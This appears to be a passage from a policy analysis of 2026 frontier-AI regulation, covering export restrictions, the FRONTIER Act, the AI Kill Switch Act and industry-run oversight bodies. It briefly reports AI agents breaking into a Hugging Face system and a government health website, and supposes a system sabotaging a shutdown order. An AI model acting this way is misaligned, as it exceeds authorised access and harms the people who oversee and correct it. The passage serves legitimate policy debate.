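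Anthropic describes these as a mix of existing work and new proposals, and does not present them as a condition of getting its models back. Still, a company that had just lost its newest products for almost three weeks was in a poor position to bargain. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The episode also showed that there was no agreed scale for judging bypasses. Anthropic started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a bypass on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests on other models were sound, the Amazon finding would presumably have scored low for added capability. A government could still dispute the score, but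 both sides would know what they disagreed about.

Anthropic did not object to the government having this kind of power. It argued that officials should block unsafe releases only through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts, and that this order met none of those tests.

### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the restriction on Mythos 5, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of customers. The Stack relayed a Bloomberg report that 20 partners had access. OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities, and that officials had asked it to start with a limited preview. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch.

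Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list. OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were participating. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, a newsletter article, describes around 20 "government-approved organizations". If officials approved each partner, rather than just receiving the names of those OpenAI had chosen, they were already deciding which businesses could use the newest tools to compete.

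OpenAI presented the arrangement as a short-term step towards wider availability. On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch. A 12-day delay is a small burden if it gives defenders time to find and repair flaws.

The government made its request five weeks before the deadline for the classified test and the voluntary framework, so officials were restricting a release before they had finished the system meant to identify which models needed special treatment. OpenAI said it was working with the administration on a "repeatable process" for later releases, which suggests that no such process existed yet.

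### The secret framework

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. A White House official confirmed this to CBS News but gave no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not say who had seen the document or when companies would begin to use it.

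On 9 September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had read the rules, while the preview had largely left out open-source developers. A company that knows how the review works can plan its launches and hiring around it, while a smaller competitor has to guess. A coalition of groups from the left and right was asking the White House to publish the rules.

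The framework was still secret on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in Lawfare, a national security law publication. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

The NSA has good reasons to keep the test secret. If it published the questions, developers could train models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would no longer mean much. The questions might also reveal which attacks worry the agency most. But those reasons do not apply to the rest of the framework. A foreign intelligence service would learn very little from the rules for choosing trusted partners or the procedure for disputing a result.

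### Is this a licensing system?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that the administration's steps together amounted to licensing, though no single step did. By its account, the administration was deciding which standards the models had to meet, who got them early and when the public could have them. Adam Conner wrote both this article and the one in Lawfare, so the two represent a single critic's view.

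The administration responds that the order itself rules out mandatory licensing and lets developers choose not to participate. Both sides can find support in what happened.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | Models under Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government used | An export licence requirement | An informal request | A voluntary framework |
| Effect on release | Both models offline for everyone | A preview for about 20 partners | Up to 30 days of government access before partners get the model |
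| Could the developer lawfully refuse? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Time until officials cleared a broad release | 18 days | 12 days | The order requires no clearance |

The executive order is voluntary on its own terms, but when OpenAI received the government's request, it had just watched officials take a competitor's models offline. The Center for American Progress calls the Anthropic order an implicit threat to every future frontier model. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* gave a milder warning that participation might be close to mandatory, because a company that stayed out would risk its reputation and invite national security scrutiny.

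OpenAI might have agreed even without the Anthropic order. It was already working with the government, and a limited preview resembles the tiered releases that developers had chosen voluntarily. Nobody outside the company can say how much the order influenced its decision, though Altman's "bad news" suggests that OpenAI would have preferred to refuse.

"De facto licensing" is a fair description of late June and early July, when two leading developers had to wait for officials before offering new models to the public. But neither company had the published criteria, decision deadline or way to appeal that a licensing system normally provides.

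### Criteria, courts and favouritism

Breaking Defense reported that Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objects to designation by "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". A developer might accept a secret test's result if it could ask someone independent to check it, but the order doesn't provide for that.

Challengers have limited recourse in court. The order includes the standard clause that it creates no rights enforceable against the government. The Export Control Reform Act, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic, exempts decisions made under it from the usual statute for challenging federal agencies. A challenger therefore has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

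Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers and is an Anthropic customer, sued the US government on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access to the models. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* quotes Legion's claim that "competitive ground lost during a suspension cannot be regained after the fact". *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion dropped the case after the government withdrew the order. That left the new reading of export law untested in court, and the department could use it again.

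Both left and right worry about favouritism. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said that a government role in choosing early users could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The left-leaning Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which officials secretly give early access to the Republican National Committee before an election and deny it to the Democratic National Committee.

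That example is hypothetical, but the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. In February, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security and labelled it a supply chain risk after it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. On 27 August, federal judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. Lin found that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*).

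A federal appeals court in Washington later sided with the government in a separate, narrower case. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*, a divided panel held that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security concerns to exclude Anthropic's models from its supply chain. Neither case concerned the export order or shows why Lutnick signed it.

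Some evidence counts against retaliation as the explanation. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, yet it too had to limit a major release four months later. The Commerce Department acted after a specific report about Fable 5's safeguards and withdrew the controls within three weeks. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

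But an honest administration would also have trouble proving its honesty under these arrangements. It could not point to a published threshold that Fable 5 had crossed, or show that it had applied the same rule to OpenAI. A company that suspected retaliation would have to look for evidence of motive, as Anthropic did in the Pentagon case. Anthropic sued in March and got Lin's ruling more than five months later, while the export order lasted 18 days.

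### Public thresholds with secret tests

The government could publish the level of capability that triggers a restriction and keep the test questions secret. US export rules for encryption offer a partial model. They identify products for control partly by the length of the key used to unscramble the data. The published threshold for a common type of encryption is 56 bits, so an engineer can tell in advance whether a product might be controlled. Exporters can ship many products above the threshold to most countries 30 days after sending the government a technical description.

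Mayer Brown suggests a similar approach for AI. Once the Commerce Department has identified the technical features that concern it, it could publish a control on them under 0Y521, a holding category in the export rules for items that have no permanent entry. Developers would then all know which thresholds worry the government. The control would also apply to every model with those features, which would make it harder to single out one company.

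The comparison with encryption holds only partly, because the length of a key is part of a product's design, and two engineers who check it will get the same number. A hacking score isn't fixed in this way, so a published threshold would also have to state the success rate and the computing budget. For example, it might cover any model that takes over a defended corporate network in at least half of its attempts, within a stated computing budget. The NSA could keep the test network secret and change it regularly.

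A developer could then build its own version of the test and roughly predict the result. If the NSA's result was very different, the developer would have grounds to ask for a review, perhaps by outside experts with security clearance. This would not settle every dispute, because a secret network might be much easier or harder than the developer's copy. But it would narrow the dispute to whether the test was fair, which experts can judge better than whether the government dislikes the company.

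A public capability threshold would not have prevented all of the Fable 5 dispute. Officials were worried about a way to bypass the model's safeguards, whereas a capability threshold applies to what the model can do without them. Officials would also have needed a published rule for how serious a bypass must be before the government intervenes, like the scale that Anthropic and its partners were drafting. Neither rule would determine who should get early access.

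By December the administration was focusing on companies' internal controls. On 3 December officials met six companies that had signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on such controls, and set dates for hiring outside auditors and convening board committees. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists no date for publishing the framework.

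## The case for a regulator created by statute

In June 2026, neither Anthropic nor the Commerce Department could cite a rule on how serious a safeguard bypass had to be before officials could take a model offline. A legislature can write such a rule in advance. It can also set a deadline for the regulator's decision and the penalty for a breach, and give the developer a way to appeal.

Those terms would bind developers that don't want to take part, which Executive Order 14409 cannot do. They would also bind the government. A president can revoke an executive order alone but needs Congress to repeal a statute, and a court can stop officials who exceed their powers under the statute. Legislators also debate in public, so voters can at least see how much risk their representatives have agreed to accept.

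Fortune's *Trump administration licensing regime for frontier AI models ad hoc and opaque* (2026) supported Anthropic's call for a statutory process. It added that someone would still have to set the thresholds for blocking a model. So far, legislators have mostly left that decision to developers.

### Amodei's proposal for an AI version of the FAA

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a regulator modelled on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs before airlines can use them. He had previously supported only transparency laws, because he thought rules written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview persuaded him that the dangers were now clear enough to regulate.

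Under his plan, models above a compute threshold would have to be tested for four risks: cyber attack, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects could do the testing. The government could then block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable.

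*Advanced AI Framework*, a policy paper from Anthropic (2026), proposes applying the duties to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of computing. A developer would also have to either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic suggests that a capability threshold might make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

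The essay is firm about blocking releases, but the paper treats it as a set of options. In one version, an agency would review the developer's reports and an outside evaluation, and look for any of four violations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required documents.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards.

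The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could require the agency to go to court first, or forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk.

The last of those restrictions would make the agency much weaker than the FAA. If a developer and its evaluator both concluded that a model was safe enough, and the paperwork was in order, the agency could do nothing even if its own experts disagreed. That would protect a developer from an official with a grudge, a reasonable worry after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. But it would also let private evaluators, whom voters cannot remove, decide what counts as a "significant" risk.

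### What the EU's AI Act decides

The EU's AI Act gives a regulator more power over frontier models than any US law does. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can present evidence that its model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using criteria that include its capabilities and its number of users.

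Developers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

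The compute figure determines which developers have these duties, but not which capabilities are too dangerous to release. The EU's Code of Practice addresses that question. Independent experts drafted it with input from industry and others, and developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attack; and harmful manipulation.

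For each risk, the signatory defines its own tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be a level that the model has not yet reached. The signatory then explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI set the tiers in its *Frontier Governance Framework* this way. A Commission official who thinks a tier is too high can argue that the company has failed in its legal duty to reduce systemic risk, but has no official tier to compare with the company's.

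### State laws

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* explains that large developers must publish safety frameworks in which they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. They must also report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours in urgent cases. Anthropic endorsed the bill but warned that its compute trigger might miss some powerful models.

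*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the reasoning behind SB 53. Legislators risk entrenching bad rules if they act too early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The law therefore lets companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government checks their claims. That evidence should help legislators write better laws later.

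California's law has inspired similar frameworks in New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois' SB 315. The version of the RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's.

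*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, compares laws and bills up to June 2026. It finds that the strictest state proposals usually failed to gain traction, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law.

A different California bill, SB 813, would have moved the decision to outside experts. The version Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 would have had the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits over injuries. Certification would have been voluntary. A private body could revise its tests more freely than a legislature could, but its decisions would also help determine whether an injured person could win compensation.

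### The FRONTIER Act

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and give developers more duties as they grow.

| Developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Additional duties |
|---|---|
| Any size | Publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks |
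| Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor every year |
| Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed verification organisation for ongoing assessment |

The developer's framework must identify the risk thresholds it uses. The under secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which could include rules on how to choose thresholds, but the bill itself contains no such rules. The verification organisations would propose their own tests when applying for a licence.

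The bill does define an acceptable level of protection. A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This is an unusually direct attempt to write the tolerated level of risk into law, but the level is very permissive. If a model were expected to bring $50 billion a year in benefits, the test would, on its face, allow expected catastrophic losses of almost $50 billion a year, even if a cheap safeguard could halve them. The "grossly disproportionate" test used in many older industries would require that safeguard.

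The under secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If Anthropic is right that dangerous models may take less computation to train over time, officials would need the power to lower the threshold.

The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes emergency powers that would let the Commerce Secretary restrict or suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew the final order only after making a new finding. The Secretary would have to give reasons for each order and state the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

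These rules would have helped Anthropic in June, though they might not have kept Claude Fable 5 online. The bill gives the power to the same official who signed the June letter, and an 18-day restriction fits easily within 45 days. But unless the danger was too urgent, he would have had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the problem first. He would also have had to put his reasons in writing.

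The bill makes these orders the only way federal officials can restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official might still avoid this limit by citing a different danger, such as use by a foreign military intelligence service, and returning to export law.

### Other federal bills

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a US House discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. The draft would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft also included a voluntary federal programme for testing models.

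In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its limits on state laws. A weak federal regulator would be worse than none if it also removed stronger state protections.

The draft was later split into separate bills. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that bills containing most of the package had passed the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which went to a different committee.

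The AI Kill Switch Act would give the government power to intervene after something had gone wrong. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow or shut them down. Rep. Ted Lieu's office announced the bill on 23 July in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill covers systems that would cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and that earn at least $500 million a year. The Homeland Security Secretary could order limits if, for example, a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, or if its unintended behaviour caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Officials would normally start with milder measures, such as disabling one capability.

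An older proposal, a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, comes closest to a pre-release licence. It would make developers submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. It too uses compute to decide which developers must take part.

### Who sets the capability threshold

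None of these laws and bills sets a capability threshold in its text. Most use compute or money to decide who has duties, and several then require developers to publish their own thresholds.

| Law or bill | What triggers its main duties | Who sets the capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | The developer, under the Code |
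| California SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois | Mainly training compute, above 10²⁶ operations in California | The developer, in its published framework |
| California SB 813 (2025 bill) | The developer's choice to seek certification | Private certifying bodies |
| FRONTIER Act | Compute, revenue and spending | The developer, subject to minimum requirements from the Commerce Department |
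| AI Kill Switch Act | Training cost and revenue | Nobody, since officials respond to incidents |

Publishing thresholds is still useful because a company cannot then quietly ignore them, and under SB 53 it can face penalties for breaking its own framework. But a company with a very high threshold could comply and still release a dangerous model. The law also does not stop one developer from choosing a higher threshold than its rivals.

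Executive Order 14409 is still the only US arrangement that has government officials set a capability threshold, and they have kept that threshold secret. A statute could combine a government threshold with the public disclosure that state laws require, but Congress has not yet tried this.

A legislature could define the harm and the tolerated risk in the statute, and require an agency to publish and regularly update the capability threshold, such as a score on a hacking test. Legislators would then have to defend the value judgement, while specialists could change the tests when newer models made them obsolete.

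### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at no less than 259–173 in the House and at 56–44 in the Senate. That improves the chances of a federal safety law, but President Trump can still veto it. His administration's preferred approach to AI legislation, published in March, explicitly opposed a new federal rulemaking body for AI, according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026).

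Rob Wiblin, a podcaster who wants much stricter AI rules, thinks a bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to end debate. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. On the November figures, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to join them, even if they all voted together. Wiblin suggests adding smaller measures, such as money for CAISI, to spending bills that a president finds hard to veto.

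Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a House vote in December. Instead, Trahan began to rewrite the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that her version, as summarized on 19 November, would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

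A bill that the current Congress does not pass will lapse in January, so supporters would have to reintroduce it. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects bipartisan interest to create some openings but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, on a proposal to override state laws for three years: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." At the same event, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued for one national standard, saying that conflicting state rules cost smaller businesses the most.

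### Australia's plan

Australia's government faces fewer obstacles of this kind, and it has a recent incident to respond to, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a government health website. Ministers called the company's disclosure inadequate. According to Piper Alderman, the government published a review of the incident on 10 November, the same day it announced its plan for mandatory standards and a new regulator.

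The plan would require frontier AI companies to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks, and respond to updated standards. It has no start date or draft law. The government has not said whether compute, capability, revenue or something else will determine which companies the plan covers. It also has not defined "serious risk", so it could still set capability thresholds itself or, like California, ask companies to publish their own.

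### Delay, staff and small firms

Even a good statute would take time to have any effect. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for frameworks, and existing large developers would have to publish their frameworks within a year of enactment. If a president signed the act in March 2027, the frameworks would be due in March 2028. By comparison, in 2026 OpenAI took less than three months to go from GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical for cybersecurity, to GPT-6.2 Astra.

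Regular review would help once the system was running. The FRONTIER Act would have the under secretary review the framework rules every year, and the European Commission can update the AI Act's compute threshold without a new law. But neither would help if legislators had chosen the wrong kind of trigger.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, has a different worry about delay. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he compares a federal agency to the DMV, the state office where Americans get driving licences, and predicts long queues for approval and a handicap against China. The risk of queues is a good argument against requiring a licence for every model, but a much weaker one against the EU's AI Act or the FRONTIER Act, neither of which requires approval before release. Delays can also happen without a statute, as OpenAI found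 when officials asked it to limit the launch of GPT-5.6.

An agency would need staff who could challenge a developer's experts. Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of OpenAI's proposals for regulation, similarly argues that the threshold definitions and assessor organisations those proposals depended on were still mostly missing, and that policymakers would have to do much of the work of creating them.

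Critics also fear that regulation will protect the largest companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle certification, while startups and open-source developers would find certification much harder. The revenue and spending thresholds partly address this objection, since a small firm that adapts an existing model would rarely meet them.

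But those thresholds can also exempt companies that ought to be covered. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new laboratory that had spent $2 billion on a frontier model and sold nothing would have no duty to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor, because its revenue would be below $50 million. Anthropic's version would cover the laboratory if it spent more than $1 billion in a year, since either high revenue or high spending is enough.

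In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a legal minimum could create "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's requirements and stop competing to do better. The danger is greatest when compliance also protects a company from lawsuits, as SB 813 proposed. Anthropic's framework would avoid this by giving compliant developers no immunity.

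### The FAA and the 737 MAX

The FAA's history is a warning for anyone who wants to copy the agency. It had certified the Boeing 737 MAX before two of the airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, a flight-control program that repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Boeing had done much of the certification work itself. The FAA allows manufacturers' employees to check designs on its behalf, and about 1,500 people at Boeing had that role, overseen by an FAA office with about 45 staff. During development, Boeing made MCAS far more powerful, increasing how far it could move part of the tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. In 2020 a House committee found that key FAA officials had not known about the change.

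The FAA delegated partly because it lacked staff. Its acting head told senators in 2019 that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. An AI agency would face the same pressure to delegate, and would have to compete with developers' salaries for a much smaller pool of experts.

An AI regulator could also miss a late change like the one to MCAS, because developers can alter a model after an evaluator has tested it. The FRONTIER Act tries to address this by requiring a new report when a developer substantially modifies a model, but the regulator would still depend on the developer to recognise and report a substantial change.

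The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would at least be independent of the companies they assess, whereas Boeing's checkers were Boeing employees. But the developer would still hire the verifier, and so the verifier would have a reason to please it. Anthropic's paper suggests an agency could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, so that companies could not shop for a lenient one.

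The 737 MAX also shows that a regulator can have the legal power to act but fail to use it in time. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nothing changed. The agency told airlines to remind pilots how to respond to the fault, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a software fix. It grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, later than China and the EU.

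## The case for an industry-funded body under government oversight

The FAA relied on Boeing's employees partly because it could not afford enough experts of its own. One possible solution is to make regulated companies pay for experts who work for a separate body that answers to the government.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body for AI under government oversight. His main model was FINRA, which polices US brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency.

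### How Hassabis's body would work

Hassabis expects industry to provide most of the money. The body would need a lot of it to hire leading researchers and buy enough computing power for large-scale tests. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. His essay doesn't specify their share of the seats, but he told Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* that he wanted a majority of independents, including winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.

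The body would choose benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and set a qualifying level. Any model that reached this level would count as "Frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether the public could download it. Models below the level, such as those from most startups and universities, would be exempt.

At first, developers of Frontier-class models would volunteer them for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test whether a model could help with cyber attacks or biological threats, and whether it deceived people or tried to get around its guardrails. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would work on the tests related to national security.

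Developers would help design the early tests. Later the body would write its own tests and keep them secret from developers, so that nobody could train a model on them. Hassabis suggests updating the tests perhaps every quarter.

He thinks the review could quickly become compulsory once it had proved "effective and robust". A frontier model would then have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading companies.

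### The qualifying level and the pass mark

The Frontier-class level determines only which models the body examines. To block a release, the body would also need a pass mark, such as a limit on how much hacking help a model may give with its safeguards on. Hassabis doesn't say who would choose the pass mark or how much risk it should allow. Presumably the board would choose it, subject to whatever powers the supervising agency had. Technical experts, rather than an elected legislature, would then decide how much risk the public should accept.

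The qualifying level could also let dangerous models go unreviewed if it rises as the best models improve. Suppose the body sets the level at 80 points on a hacking benchmark in 2027, then raises it to 95 in 2028. A model that scores 85 would need a review in 2027 but not in 2028, though it could do just as much damage.

Hassabis is worried about low-cost imitators as well as the leading developers. He told Axios that within 18 months, open-source models beyond any government's control could have today's hacking abilities, along with much more serious biological and nuclear ones. The body could address this by setting a fixed threshold for dangerous capabilities and requiring a review of any model that reached it, even if it was no longer near the frontier.

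### Industry's expertise and public authority

The best argument for the proposal is that developers and governments each lack something the other has. Developers have researchers and computing power, which government testing offices often struggle to get. ETV Bharat reports that industry insiders worry CAISI lacks the expertise and funding to examine the most complex models properly. A body funded by industry fees would not have to wait for Congress to increase its budget and could offer salaries closer to what developers pay.

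An industry-funded body could also work faster than a regulator that has to follow a statutory timetable. Hassabis wants new tests every quarter, compared with the FRONTIER Act's yearly review of its rules. Because the body would see models from several developers, it could hold them all to the same threshold, which no company can do with its own framework.

The government could legally require reluctant developers to take part, and it could supply secret information about what foreign hackers can already do. A supervising agency could also hear appeals from developers and overrule the body if it became too friendly with the companies that fund it.

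Hassabis told Axios that the June restrictions on Anthropic's models were "a bit of a wake-up call". The body he proposes might have helped, since it would probably have tested Claude Fable 5 before launch, and its staff could have quickly judged how much the bypass found by Amazon's researchers added to an attacker's abilities. But the Commerce Department would have kept its export powers, and an official who distrusted the body's judgement could still have used them. To prevent that, Congress would have to limit those powers, as the FRONTIER Act tries to do.

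### Altman's alternative

Several of Hassabis's competitors praised the proposal, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who called it "excellent". A week later, Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that support was building.

The heads of the three leading companies still disagreed about who should have the final say. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release from its first day. Altman proposed a third approach, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world. Axios describes his plan as a US-led international forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. It would use access to frontier models and markets to make countries and companies comply.

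That would give the forum more influence abroad than a purely American body would have. But whoever issued the certificates would be judging an applicant's safety and deciding who could use the most capable tools in the same act, and those decisions are better kept apart. If a government lost access, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the reason was weak safety rules or a quarrel with Washington.

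### The White House draft stalls

Hassabis had briefed the Trump administration, other developers and European officials before he published the essay. He told Axios that the feedback from the administration was "very positive", and he hoped the body would be working before the end of the year. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy treated federal action as imminent. Two of the three had been senior AI officials, at the NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

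The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, according to an account by 李 (2026) of The Information's reporting, the Chinese-language *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The work stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly objected. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. These explanations can both be true, since officials who already disliked the idea could cite the two executives' objections. Both explanations come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information.

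The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. This reversed the order in Hassabis's essay, where the United States would establish the body and developers would then submit their models to it.

### What SAFA would do

The three companies went ahead with SAFA, but without the federal supervision they had first wanted. According to 李, SAFA would have four main tasks:

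- Support outside testing of models before release.
- Write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
- Specify how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made voluntarily.
- Certify independent auditors.

It would also set the benchmarks that determine which models need an assessment, much as Hassabis proposed.

The third task could matter a lot. OpenAI, for example, has promised safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of a High model. If SAFA said how many forbidden requests a model could answer before its safeguards failed that standard, it would take over part of a decision that OpenAI's chief executive now makes.

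The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this work, but some members wanted SAFA to supplement CAISI's tests because they doubted CAISI had enough resources. Nobody had settled how the two bodies would divide the work or avoid duplicating it.

If SAFA wrote the standards and CAISI ran the tests, a government office would at least produce the scores, but a body created by developers would have chosen what to measure. If both ran tests, a developer might get two different results and would publicise the better one, so the two organisations would need to agree in advance which result counted.

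Stan reports that SAFA's enforcement powers have not been set out. The difference from Hassabis's plan is clearest when a model does badly.

| | Hassabis's body at first | Hassabis's body once review is compulsory | SAFA, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government oversight | Yes | Yes | None planned |
| Review before release | Voluntary, up to 30 days | Required | Support for outside tests, with SAFA's own testing undecided |
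| If a model does badly | The developer can still release it | The developer cannot deploy it in the US | Not set out |

SAFA could perhaps expel a member or publish a bad result. Either might deter a bank or a hospital that was about to buy the model. But a developer that expected to make billions from a release might accept the embarrassment.

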